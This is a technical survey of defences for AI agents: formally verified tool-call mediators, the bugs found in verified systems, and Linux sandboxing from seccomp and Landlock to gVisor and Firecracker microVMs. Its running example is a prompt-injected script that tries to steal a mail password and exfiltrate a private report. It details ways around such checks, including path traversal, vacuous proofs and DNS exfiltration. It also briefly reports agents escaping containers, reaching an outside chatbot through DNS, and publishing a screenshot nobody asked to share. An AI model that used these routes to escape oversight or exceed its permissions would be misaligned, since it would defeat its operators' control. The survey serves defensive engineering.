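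The soundness theorem states that if the abstract system is safe under havoc semantics and the concrete system refines it, then every step of every concrete run satisfies Π_I, whatever strategy the model follows. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. By the first condition, the two systems start in matching states. If their states match after *i* steps, the second condition provides an abstract step that takes the model's next action and leads to matching states after *i* + 1 steps. Repeating this builds an abstract run with the same actions that the model chose. The abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions, so Π_M holds at each step of this run. The third condition then implies that Π_I holds at each concrete step.

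### The premise about deployed systems

The theorem is about events in a transition system. A corollary extends it to the effects the report's owner cares about, such as emails and network connections. If every externally visible effect of the deployed system corresponds to some event in the concrete transition system, then every such effect satisfies Π_I.

The proof assumes complete mediation, which the isolation layer has to supply. If the agent's Python script uploads the report without going through the mediator, the transition system contains no event for the upload. The report has left the machine, even though every recorded event satisfies the policy and the theorem is still true.

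The premise belongs to the trusted base, and so do several other things:

- The policy Π_I itself.
- The Dafny verifier, and the compiler that turns verified Dafny into Python.
- The code that converts the model's text into a value of type `Action` and passes it to the verified loop.
- The relations R and Q.

The last item seems stricter than the theorem requires. The theorem's conclusion refers only to the concrete system and Π_I, so a badly chosen relation can make the proof fail but cannot make a false conclusion provable. The method's main appeal is that the trusted base does not include the language model, its prompt or its training.

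Moon and Varshney name three sources of failure: the refinement proof may fail, which Dafny reports; an effect may bypass the modelled interface; or the policy may omit something its owner wanted, which is a specification gap. The transition system also limits the proof because it leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware behaviour. If the toy mediator handled two calls at once, both could find the log empty before either added to it, and Alice would receive two emails despite a valid proof.

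### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs an agent as a graph of connected steps. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy restricts file reads to a configured workspace directory and tool calls to a list of allowed tools, and it sets a fixed maximum number of steps. It is much simpler than the Agenra policy for the report task because it has no rules about recipients or the origin of data.

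For reads, the proved condition is that each path starts with the name of the workspace directory. If that directory is `/work`, the path `/work/../private/report` meets the condition but leads outside the directory. Unless other code resolves such paths before the check, a read could meet the proved condition and still break the intended rule that reads stay inside the workspace.

Writing specifications and refinement proofs by hand is slow, so the researchers had language models write them in a seven-phase pipeline. An obvious danger is a specification that merely restates whatever the code does. To prevent this, the step that derives the safety property sees the interface but not the implementation. The pipeline then applies three checks, or gates, before the final verification:

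- The Dafny text must parse and type-check within thirty seconds.
- A version of the proof with its main invariant and its arguments removed must fail.
- A version with a deliberately planted modelling error must also fail.

The researchers ran the pipeline on two test flows, a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. They made four runs in total to compare results with and without the restriction on what the property-writing step could see. All the proofs succeeded. Once the proofs were written, Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a flow. The language models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

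One of the successful proofs placed no limit on which documents the retrieval agent could read. The agent may read a document only if it is on an allowed list, but the researchers' template for safety properties had fields for file paths and tool calls and none for documents. When the property-writing step had no access to the implementation, it recorded each document in the tool-call field and required it to be on the allowed list. This was the wrong field, but the condition still restricted what the agent could read. When the step had access to the implementation, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty throughout. The safety condition then required only that every item in an empty list be allowed, which is true of any program, so Dafny verified it.

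All three gates passed this specification. Their mutations test the invariant that the refinement depends on, which was sound here. The mutations do not test whether each safety condition ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every condition applies to at least one case in some reachable state. For the toy mediator, the owner could ask for a proof that the email to Alice is possible. If the model of the system contains no way to send mail, "all mail goes to Alice" is true but worthless, and that proof would fail.

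### Why a wide interface weakens the guarantee

Suppose the toy mediator gains a third action, Run(*code*), which executes a Python script. The theorem still applies, and the proof needs only one more case. But the policy can refer only to the action, the event and the states before and after. If the event is "the script ran", the policy can allow scripts or forbid them, but it cannot distinguish a script that adds up a column from one that uploads the report. LeanGuard has the same problem with shell commands.

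A narrow interface gives an agent no way to express many harmful effects. Moon and Varshney observe that if the interface includes a generic shell or a command that evaluates code, the guarantee rests entirely on that one primitive. The strength of the result therefore depends on the framework author's choices, and coding agents benefit least because they are of little use without a shell.

A wide interface also takes more work to verify, because each kind of action adds cases to the proof. PocketFlow has four kinds, and the researchers leave open whether the method works for frameworks with dozens of actions and more complicated dispatch.

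### Connecting the proof to running code

A theorem about a design has limited value if the deployed program differs from it. PocketFlow's verified code is written in Dafny and compiled to Python, so whether the theorem holds for the running program depends on the compiler. Two projects on ordinary access control connect proofs to running programs in other ways, with different drawbacks.

#### Testing the program against a verified model

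Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what to which resource. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of its decision engine, a readable Lean model of about 1,700 lines and the production Rust code, which is roughly ten times as long. The team proved several properties of the Lean model, including that a satisfied "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" and that the engine denies a request when no permit applies.

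The team uses differential random testing to check that the product behaves like the model. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, and both the model and the product process them. If their outputs differ, at least one of them has a bug. The tests run daily for six hours per target and cover millions of inputs for most targets.

This method, together with random tests of properties that the model does not cover, found 21 bugs. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the Lean model did not. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. The team found four more bugs while writing proofs, including one in which the validator, which checks policies in advance, never finished. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

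Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. The most worrying one for a mediator was in the Rust implementation of `in`, which checks whether a user belongs to a group. A rule that forbids interns from doing something depends on this check, and the test generators had not produced an input that exposed the error. Others were in the parser and public APIs, where the tests either did not produce malformed policies or did not call the relevant functions. The team fixed all nine.

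A proved property can also be weaker than it sounds. Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation ends in an error, so if a forbid rule refers to a misspelt attribute, a permit may let the request through. This is consistent with the theorem about forbid rules, because a rule that failed to evaluate is not satisfied. Cedar has a validator to catch such mistakes, and the team proved that if it accepts a policy and requests follow the declared format, evaluation cannot produce a type error. LeanGuard denies the call when a forbid rule fails to evaluate, so its safety in this case does not depend on someone having run a validator.

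The Cedar team could have deployed the Lean version, which was slightly faster in tests (a median of 6 microseconds per decision, against 10 for Rust). They decided against it because few programmers know Lean, its libraries are limited, and the C code it generates is hard to debug. LeanGuard and Agenra do run compiled Lean, which avoids the gap between model and product but relies on the Lean compiler being correct.

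#### Generating the program from the specification

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) starts from security gateways that had correct policies but faulty enforcement code. In the OPNsense firewall, one check looked for a permitted page name anywhere in a web address, so an attacker could reach a restricted page by appending a permitted name to its address.

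Their solution treats authorization as a question of format. The gate puts the user's role and permissions, eight rules and the request into a buffer of 75 bytes, and a specification defines which buffers are well formed:

accept ⇔ (*c* < *N*) ∧ (*m*₁ ∨ … ∨ *m*₈)

Here *c* is the number of recent requests in the session, *N* is the limit, and *mᵢ* is true if the request matches rule *i* on path, method, role and permissions. EverParse, a generator of verified parsers, turns the 245-line specification into almost 4,000 lines of C. An automatic solver helps prove that, for every possible buffer, this C code accepts the buffer exactly when the formula is true. The rules are part of the buffer, so one proof covers every policy that fits the format, and an administrator can edit the rules without a new proof. Unused rule slots contain a path that no request can have, so an empty policy denies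 everything.

This proof covers the deployed decision code directly, but not everything that code depends on. The researchers argue on paper that the buffer represents the policy correctly. A short piece of unverified code copies the values into the buffer, and if it put a value in the wrong position, even a correct parser would decide on the wrong data. The researchers list nine assumptions. One is that the C compiler is correct, and three concern the operating-system kernel on which they run the gate.

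The policy language is also narrow. It has no wildcards, and it could not express the report policy because it has no rules about where data came from and cannot impose a lasting limit of one email. Its only counter covers all of a session's requests and resets after a minute. A single proof for 32 rules ran out of memory at 24 gigabytes. The researchers could verify 512 rules in about 17 minutes by splitting them into groups of eight, but this requires extra unverified code to combine the groups' answers.

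Iammongkol and colleagues acknowledge that both their method and Cedar's move the need for trust elsewhere but don't remove it. For a small and stable set of rules, generated code is more closely tied to the proof. Cedar's approach suits a richer language that programmers have to maintain, but its random tests may miss errors.

Developers can also translate ordinary source code into the language of a proof assistant and verify the translation. The translator then becomes part of the trusted base. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, a tool that translates Rust into F* for verification, and reports three classes of discrepancy between the original program and the one verified.

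### Where verified software has failed

Agent mediators are too new to have a long record of defects, but other verified software has one. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and found 16 bugs. The last column of the table gives the part of an agent deployment that plays a similar role.

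| Location | Bugs | Example | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | None | The decision procedure |
| Unverified code around it | 11 | One client request became several commands because the code did not escape line breaks | Tool-call parser and database adapter |
| Specification | 2 | A server without duplicate detection still passed verification | The formal policy |
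| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool could report a false program as verified | Dafny and its build scripts |

Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is informative because the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for such bugs. They counted 12 protocol bugs among one year's reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, the results suggest that the proofs worked where they applied. A verified component can fail on a proved property only if its code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that lets it pass.

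The specification bug in the table was in IronFleet, whose proof style Moon and Varshney follow. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard the feature as part of the property they had set out to prove. The same omission in an email mediator's specification would allow Alice to receive two copies of an email. The other specification bug resembles PocketFlow's empty condition. An assertion in a test program repeated the condition of the branch that contained it, so the assertion was always true.

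IronFleet's tools also undermine the assurance that Dafny will report a failed proof. When the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary followed by a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, reported success and built the program. The prover did crash in practice, because the distribution included incompatible libraries. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a more recent case of the same kind, in which reviewers found a spurious proof that arose where two trusted components read the same text. The paper recommends testing any two such components against each other, which would apply to a mediator and a mail library that both interpret an address field.

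Evidence from cryptography, where verified code has reached products such as Firefox, is broadly similar. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a library that Bhargavan helped develop. The team twice found errors in the library's specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C code that adapts the library to different platforms, although that code has only 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines of generated code.

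Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the Signal messenger's new encryption protocol. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about data encoding. The running code may still be correct despite such errors, but the affected proofs are no longer a reason to believe it is. If these findings hold up, the verified part of a system deserves more suspicion than the 2017 study alone suggests.

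Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking an implementation and checking whether verification fails. Their tool disabled pieces of IronFleet's code at random, and for one function it took an average of 8,015 attempts to rediscover the seven-line change. A mediator's developers could run this test with little effort, because a mediator is much smaller and its owner knows which rules matter. In the toy mediator, for example, one could delete the line that adds Alice to the log and run Dafny again. If the program still verifies, the formal policy does not limit the agent to one email.

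## What syscall filters, containers, user-space kernels and microVMs confine

The mediator's proof does not cover the system calls that the report agent's Python script makes, so a separate mechanism must control which of them succeed. Linux offers several, which differ in how much of each call they can examine and how much privileged code a hostile script can reach.

Suppose a hidden instruction in the report has led the agent to write a script that does more than add up a column. The script opens `/work/report.csv`, as it should. It also opens `/home/owner/mail-password`, which would let it send mail without going through the mediator. It then connects to a stranger's server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to upload both files.

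To open a file, the script puts a number in one processor register and the arguments in others, then transfers control to the kernel. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, the number for opening a file is 257, and one argument is a pointer, the memory address where the text of the path begins. The number for making a connection is 42, and its arguments include a pointer to the server's address and port. The isolation layer should allow the script to open the report but refuse the password file and the connection. The two file requests may differ only in the path text stored in memory.

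### Seccomp filters

Seccomp is a Linux feature that runs a small filter program before each system call. The filter receives the call's number, its raw arguments and the processor architecture. It returns a verdict, such as allowing the call, failing it with an error, killing the process or referring the call to a supervising program. If a process has several filters, the most severe verdict applies. Child processes inherit the filters, so the script cannot escape them by starting another program.

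A seccomp filter cannot follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this as an advantage, because the contents of memory could change between the filter's check and the kernel's use of them. But programs pass a file's path as a pointer, so the filter cannot distinguish opening the report from opening the mail password. Refusing every `openat` call (number 257 on x86-64) would also prevent Python from starting, because Python has to open its own library files.

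The connection is easier to stop because a script that adds up a column needs no network, so the filter can refuse call 42 whatever the destination. Blocking the creation of internet sockets, the endpoints that all such traffic needs, is more thorough, since a program can also send data without first making a connection. The type of socket is a plain number, so the filter can read it. The filter also has to check the architecture, because some processors support several calling conventions and the same call number can mean different operations under each.

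Seccomp relies on the Linux kernel being correct. Every system call that the filter allows runs kernel code with full control of the machine. A bug in that code could expose every file and process, including a mediator on the same machine. The filter reduces this risk by blocking access to rarely used kernel code. The seccomp documentation describes system call filtering as a tool for building sandboxes and warns that it is not a sandbox itself.

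### Landlock and rules about paths

Landlock, another Linux feature, can allow access to one of the two files and block the other. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), a process lists the directories it may use and what it may do in them, then applies these rules to itself without administrator rights. It can add restrictions later but cannot remove any, and its child processes inherit them. The agent framework could start Python with permission to read only `/work` and Python's own files. The script could then open the report but not the mail password.

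Landlock attaches a rule to a directory rather than to a path string. It therefore blocks access to `/work/../private/report`, which meets the condition proved for PocketFlow but leads outside the permitted directory.

The network rules are coarser because they specify TCP or UDP ports but not addresses. The upload fails if the framework permits no ports. But if the framework permits port 443 so the script can fetch exchange rates, the script can also use that port to reach the stranger's server.

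Salaün also lists several things Landlock does not restrict. A process can still use a file it opened before applying the rules, so a framework that has the password file open must close it before starting the script. The rules also cannot yet stop a process from looking up a file's size and dates or changing the file's permissions.

The protection also depends on the kernel version. Rules for UDP, for example, need version 10 of Landlock's interface, which older kernels lack. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies only the rules that the running kernel supports. This makes sense for an ordinary application, since some protection is better than none. But it is a poor default when a proof about the mediator depends on the sandbox, because one of the proof's assumptions could fail on an older kernel without anyone noticing. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead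 presents a sandbox for agent code that refuses to run on a kernel without the features it needs.

Sandlock combines Landlock with seccomp and adds a supervisor for checks that neither can make. When the script tries to connect, the seccomp filter suspends the call and notifies the supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the destination address and checks the copy against a list of permitted destinations. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection for the script using the copy, so the script cannot change the address after the check. Sandlock can therefore allow the exchange-rate service and refuse the stranger's server, even though both use port 443.

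Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or connect to an unlisted host, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. The checks tested the stated rules but did not include an attacker trying to break out. Sandlock's trusted base includes the supervisor, the agent framework and the host kernel. If the supervisor approved the wrong address, the script could upload the report. A kernel bug could expose the whole machine. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

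### Namespaces, control groups and containers

A container, such as one started with Docker, gives a process a restricted view of the machine, mainly through namespaces. A process in its own mount namespace has its own tree of files, and one in its own network namespace has its own network interfaces and routes. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use.

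Inside a container, the kernel looks up `/home/owner/mail-password` in the container's own file tree. Unless the operator has mounted the owner's home directory there, the file doesn't exist and the call fails. The operator does mount `/work`, so the report opens normally. The connection fails in a network namespace with no route to the outside, but under Docker's usual configuration, which connects a container to the internet through the host, the upload would succeed.

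Control groups, which don't affect either call, stop a script that tries to exhaust the machine's memory. Sandlock does the same by counting the memory a process requests through system calls. Wang and Zheng consider that sufficient for buggy code, but say control groups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug that gives the script control exposes the host and every other container. A mistake in the container's configuration can do the same. Namespaces can also make more kernel code reachable. According to Salaün, an unprivileged process may create a user namespace, inside which it holds every administrative capability. Recent versions of Landlock can forbid this. Operators who combine Landlock with containers need to be careful about paths, because many containers use OverlayFS to assemble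 their file tree from layers, and a Landlock rule about one layer does not apply to the assembled tree.

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (March 2026) reports a benchmark by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in which agents built on then-frontier models escaped from some containers with known weaknesses. Stronger models have come out since.

### gVisor's user-space kernel

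Seccomp, Landlock and namespaces rely for enforcement on the same large kernel that the script can still call. gVisor's documentation gives this as the reason for its different design, which places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the script and the host. The Sentry is a program that runs without kernel privileges and implements system calls, memory management and signals itself. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the purpose as additional defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs.

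When the script opens a file, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry, which does not pass it to the host kernel and cannot open host files itself. For a file outside the sandbox, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process that handles access to the files the operator has made available. The Gofer can supply the report from `/work` but should not supply the mail password, because the operator never mounted the directory that contains it.

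Each gVisor container has its own network stack, so the Sentry also carries out the script's connect call. It sends the resulting traffic out through the container's network interface. Whether the traffic reaches the stranger's server depends on the network the operator has attached. gVisor isolates the script from the host kernel's system calls but does not by itself block any destination.

A bug in the Sentry could give the script control of the Sentry process, and with it everything inside the sandbox, including the report. To reach the host, the attacker would still need a flaw in the seccomp and namespace mechanisms that gVisor uses to confine its own processes, or in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry uses. A bug in the Gofer would threaten the password file more directly, because the Gofer accesses host files. The trusted base is therefore the Sentry, the Gofer and a reduced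 part of the host kernel.

The Sentry reimplements Linux, so some programs may depend on behaviour that it doesn't reproduce. Wang and Zheng warn that this can affect build tools. Perot and Chen (2026) give some evidence that the problem has become smaller. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on the gVisor project's own blog, they describe running three different agents, the Chrome browser and even Docker inside gVisor. One of the programs needed fixed network addresses because Docker's usual way of looking up other containers by name did not work with gVisor's network stack. Some of the agents ran as root, which has unlimited rights on a normal Linux system, but root inside a gVisor sandbox has no such rights on the host.

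### Firecracker and other microVMs

A microVM gives the script its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which runs on virtual hardware. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, uses the processor and the host kernel to provide that hardware. Firecracker is a widely used monitor from AWS.

When the script tries to open the mail password, the guest kernel looks for the path on the virtual disk, does not find it, and returns an error. The host takes no part in this decision. If the script opens the report, which the operator has copied onto the disk, the host receives only requests to read numbered blocks. For the connection, the guest kernel creates packets and gives them to a virtual network card. The monitor forwards them to the host, whose network rules determine whether they go further.

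If the script takes control of the guest kernel through a bug, it becomes the administrator of a machine that contains little besides the report. To reach the owner's files, it would need a second bug, in the monitor, the host's virtualization code or the processor. Firecracker's designers tried to make such bugs rarer by keeping the virtual hardware minimal. According to AWS, the only devices are a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. AWS also wrote Firecracker in Rust, which prevents many common memory errors.

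Protecting the host does not require trusting the guest kernel, but enforcing any rule inside the guest does. If the operator uses Landlock within the microVM to separate two scripts, a script that controls the guest kernel can bypass that separation. A mediator inside the same guest would also be exposed to that script.

### SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on a Mac

Many developers run agents on macOS, where Landlock and Linux containers require a Linux virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM built for this case. A developer types one command, and a monitor based on Apple's Virtualization framework starts a small Linux guest and shares the current directory with it. The coding agent, Claude Code, runs inside the guest. The threat model assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges there.

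If the owner starts SideKernel in the directory that contains the report, the script can open the report but cannot reach the mail password elsewhere on the Mac. The agent can use a special command to request another file, which the Mac transfers only if the user approves. But the shared directory is writable, so the script can also change or delete the report and everything else in that directory. Prasakis accepts this risk because coding agents normally work this way and their users expect it.

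SideKernel controls network access with a single switch. When it is on, the guest can reach only the service that runs the Claude model, so the upload to the stranger's server fails; otherwise, outbound traffic is open and the upload succeeds. The agent can turn the switch on from inside the guest, but only the user can approve turning it off. SideKernel cannot allow other chosen destinations, and it does not record which destinations the agent has contacted. It also automatically makes any port the agent opens in the guest available on the Mac. A hostile agent could offer a malicious service there, which Prasakis lists as another accepted risk.

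These choices followed an informal survey of 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 currently used a sandbox, and 35 had never used one, including 21 who had never considered it. The respondents came from Prasakis's own contacts and courses, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among developers in general. Because a sandbox only protects people who install it, the survey gives some support to trading strictness for convenience.

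Prasakis then compared five products on 23 yes-or-no tests of convenience. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The person who scored the tests had also developed SideKernel. The tests cover features such as copying images into a session, so they provide no evidence that any of the five is secure. The argument that SideKernel is secure relies on the general design of microVMs, and its code has not had a formal security review. Prasakis leaves open whether a microVM is better than Seatbelt, the policy-based sandbox built into macOS, because the answer depends on the threat model.

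### Start-up time, memory and slowdown

Prasakis published no performance figures for SideKernel. Measurements of other systems come from project documentation and papers on agent workloads. *Caging the Agents* (2026) used gVisor for healthcare agents, and *Airlock* (2026) tested its own sandbox with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The tests measured different things, so the table gives the conditions for each.

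| System | Cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 5 ms added at start-up; no measurable loss of database throughput | `/bin/echo` and the Redis database on a six-core workstation with 8 GB of memory |
| Docker | About 44 times Sandlock's total start-up time; 76% of normal database throughput | Same programs and workstation |
| gVisor | 2 to 5 ms per new TCP connection; sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower | Agents on Kubernetes, calling models hosted by AWS |
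| Firecracker | At most 125 ms until the guest's first program starts; at most 5 MiB of memory for the monitor | 2 virtual processors, 256 MiB of guest memory, a tuned guest kernel |
| Airlock | Local tool calls 23% slower (1.28 s instead of 1.04 s) | OpenClaw, six runs per task |

Sandlock took about 6 ms in total to run `/bin/echo`, which only prints text, while Docker took roughly a quarter of a second. Wang and Zheng also list about 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but they did not benchmark either. The Firecracker limits in the table come from Firecracker's specification. AWS also reports a start in under 125 ms on an i3.metal server with the default microVM, which has one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory, according to Firecracker's documentation. The specification's limit does not include the time Python takes to start.

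Preparing the software can take far longer than starting the isolation. *Readie* (2026) timed a container that had to download its custom image before running code with three Python packages. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the image. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of an environment with the packages already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An operator cannot always prepare the right snapshot in advance, because agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions.

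Once the sandbox is running, the delay it adds is usually small compared with the time the model takes to respond. In *Caging the Agents*, each model response took between 0.5 and 3 seconds, so a few milliseconds per connection made little difference. Model calls accounted for more than 70% of total time in the *Airlock* tests. Airlock did not slow disk-heavy tool calls, but it made memory-heavy ones 20% slower and network-heavy ones 39% slower. With gVisor, file reads added the most delay. This may noticeably slow a coding agent that searches thousands of files, but the report script reads only one. Sandlock's supervisor adds about 35 microseconds to each small network exchange, which is negligible next to a model call.

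Memory use can matter more for a provider that hosts many agents. *TideSand* (2026) observes that agent sandboxes use the processor in short bursts but keep their memory between them. Firecracker's 5 MiB limit covers only the monitor, not the guest's memory. If a thousand microVMs each use 256 MiB, they occupy about 250 GiB even while they wait for model output. According to the gVisor project, gVisor's resource use is closer to that of an ordinary process because it does not reserve a fixed amount of memory for a guest. *TideSand* also describes systems that reclaim or compress the memory of idle sandboxes.

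The report task runs only one or two scripts, so the overhead of any of these options is acceptable. The owner can choose by how much code each one leaves open to attack by the script, which favours gVisor or a microVM. Wang and Zheng consider a workload in which an agent on a developer's machine runs dozens of short commands a minute. Starting a new container for each command would cause a noticeable delay, but keeping one sandbox open for the whole session avoids most of it.

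### What a permitted connection can carry

Suppose the owner allows the script to connect to a mail server. Seccomp has access to a socket number and a pointer, Landlock to a port, and Sandlock's supervisor to an address. A microVM's monitor handles packets. If the connection is encrypted, none of them can identify the recipient or tell the summary from the report. A second email may be only a few more writes to an open connection. Payments have the same problem because the payee, amount and reason are all inside the encrypted request.

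Sandlock can also inspect web requests by routing them through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path, so an operator could allow a script to fetch a page but not to submit a form. For encrypted traffic, the script's environment must trust an extra certificate that lets the proxy decrypt it. These rules do not establish what a permitted request means, so a request to the right payment page may still pay the wrong invoice.

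Sandlock can also separate the capabilities by running a task as a chain of stages with different permissions, joined by pipes. The first stage could read the report without network access, and the second could use the network without access to `/work`, so it could not open the report itself. But Sandlock does not examine what passes through the pipe, and Wang and Zheng point out that a compromised first stage can still influence the data the next one receives. If the first stage writes the whole report into the pipe, the second can upload it.

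Perot and Chen's demonstration includes a harmless case of the same kind. They asked an agent inside gVisor to take a screenshot of a website. The agent's chat window could not display the image, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link, although nobody had told it to publish anything. gVisor did not block the upload because the agent had permission to use the network. The screenshot showed gVisor's public website, but the same steps would have worked for an image of the private report.

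## Leaving the agent no exit except through the mediator

An agent with an open connection can send the private report as easily as the public summary, and no isolation mechanism can distinguish the two once the traffic is encrypted. The report's owner can avoid this problem by giving the sandbox only a channel that ends at the mediator.

The mediator's proof depends on the same arrangement. Its soundness theorem covers events at the tool-call interface, and it extends to real emails and uploads only if every external effect passes through that interface, as Moon and Varshney assume. In a deployment, this assumption has two parts. Code in the sandbox must have no channel to the outside except those the owner provides. The program at the far end of each channel must also submit each action to the mediator before performing it, and perform only what the mediator admitted. An isolation layer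 can ensure the first part. The second depends on software outside the sandbox, so even a perfect sandbox cannot guarantee it.

### Closing the exits

Suppose the report agent starts out in an ordinary container, with internet access and the mail password in an environment variable. Its owner can get from there to complete mediation in five steps:

1. Remove the network device. A filter that blocks unlisted destinations is weaker, because it has to cover every protocol. Even looking up a server's address can leak data, since the lookup (a DNS query) sends the name to a server that the domain's owner controls, and the name can contain anything. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. A sandbox with no network device cannot send such queries.
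2. Remove ambient credentials, which are secrets that any code can use simply because it runs in the right place. Examples are passwords in configuration files and the keys that a cloud provider's metadata service gives to any program on a machine. Without the mail password, the script could not log in to the mail server even if it found a way to reach it.
3. Add one channel to the host. In a Firecracker microVM this can be a vsock, a direct link between guest and host that leads nowhere else. Everything that leaves the sandbox then goes first to a program that the owner chose.
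4. Put a broker at the other end, a service that holds the mail password and performs approved effects. The agent asks it to email a particular stored value to Alice. The broker passes this request to the mediator and logs in to the mail server only if the mediator admits it.
5. Check what comes back. The script works on a copy of the report, and its files reach the owner's disk only through a program that decides on each one.

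The fourth step needs care because some brokers only protect the password. A credential proxy, for example, lets the agent write its own request to the mail service and adds the password before forwarding it. The agent never learns the password but can still use it to send mail to anyone, without limit. For the report task, the broker should accept only a recipient and a reference to a stored value, and compose the message to the mail server itself. The mediator can then apply its rules about recipients, origins and quotas, because the broker's request has the same fields as the tool call in the proof.

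### Running a shell without modelling it

No mediator can reliably predict what a shell command or a Python script will do. LeanGuard rejects such calls for this reason, and a generic shell can make Moon and Varshney's guarantee largely empty. If the only way out of the sandbox is through the mediator, the mediator can let the script run without predicting what it will do.

The toy mediator can be extended with the action Run(*code*). Running a script changes files and memory inside the sandbox but nothing outside it, so the event for this step is "none", as it is for a refusal. The policy restricts only steps that send mail or change the record of what was sent, so every Run step satisfies it, whatever the code contains. If the script needs something from outside the sandbox, it has to send a request through the channel, and the mediator receives that request as a separate action such as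 Send(*x*).

The proof now needs only a complete list of the sandbox's exits, not a model of Python. That list is short and stays the same when the agent writes or installs a new program. But only the isolation layer justifies the claim that there are no other exits. If the sandbox has an unlisted exit, the proof does not apply to the system the owner is running.

For the Python step in the report task, the division of work looks like this:

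| What the script does | Result | Mediator involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a column in its copy of the report | Succeeds | No |
| Starts other programs, or deletes every file it can find | Succeeds, but affects only the sandbox | No |
| Searches for the mail password | Fails, because only the broker has it | No |
| Connects directly to a stranger's server | Fails, because there is no network device | No |
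| Requests today's exchange rates | Broker fetches them if the policy permits | Yes |
| Requests an email with the raw report as its body | Refused, because the body is Confidential | Yes |
| Offers a file with the column total for the owner's disk | Written if the policy permits | Yes |

The mediator also has to label the script's output. It cannot track data through arbitrary Python, so it should give the output the join of the labels of everything the sandbox has received.

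This is safe only if the mediator tracks every input. The closed sandbox also helps with this, because downloads arrive through the same channel as everything else. Once the broker has delivered a page from an untrusted source, the mediator can mark all later output as untrusted. Sanitize, the trusted function that selects the public fields, has to run outside the sandbox on the original report. If it ran inside, the script could alter Sanitize and obtain a Public label for private text.

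### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an open-source system in its first release, applies this arrangement to coding agents. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent runs inside the microVM, so its calls to the language model must also go through the host. On the host, a background program called the daemon receives everything that comes over the vsock. A separate program, the signer, applies a policy to each command the host starts in the microVM, each outbound connection and each file the owner writes back. It signs a record of each decision. The signer acts as the mediator, and the daemon and its network proxy act as the broker.

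#### From a request to a connection

Suppose the report script requests exchange rates from a host that the owner has listed:

1. A small program in the guest forwards the request over the vsock to the proxy.
2. The proxy looks up the host's address. It refuses private addresses, cloud metadata services and the host machine's own addresses.
3. The signer decides whether to allow the connection.
4. The proxy connects to the address that it checked, so the domain's owner cannot switch the name to a different address between the check and the connection.
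5. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy confirms that the server name in the opening message matches the requested host before it forwards anything.

The order is different for a destination that is not on the list. The signer decides first, and then a person on the host has two minutes to approve the connection. The proxy looks up the address only after both have approved, because the lookup itself could carry data out.

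#### Secrets and files

The guest never receives the real value of a protected key, only a placeholder that ends in 32 random digits. The owner ties the key to particular hosts and to one header, a labelled field at the start of a web request. When the placeholder appears in that header on a request to one of those hosts, the proxy replaces it with the real key. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, and removes the real key from replies in case a server repeats it. Box also leaves common credential files, such as SSH keys, out of the guest's copy of the workspace. If it finds a protected value in any remaining file, it does not start the job.

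Changes to the workspace leave the microVM as a patch against the original files. After the job ends, the owner runs a command that parses the patch and checks that git reads it the same way. The signer then allows or denies each file. Box writes the files only if the signer allows all of them, but if a write fails partway through, Box does not undo the earlier ones.

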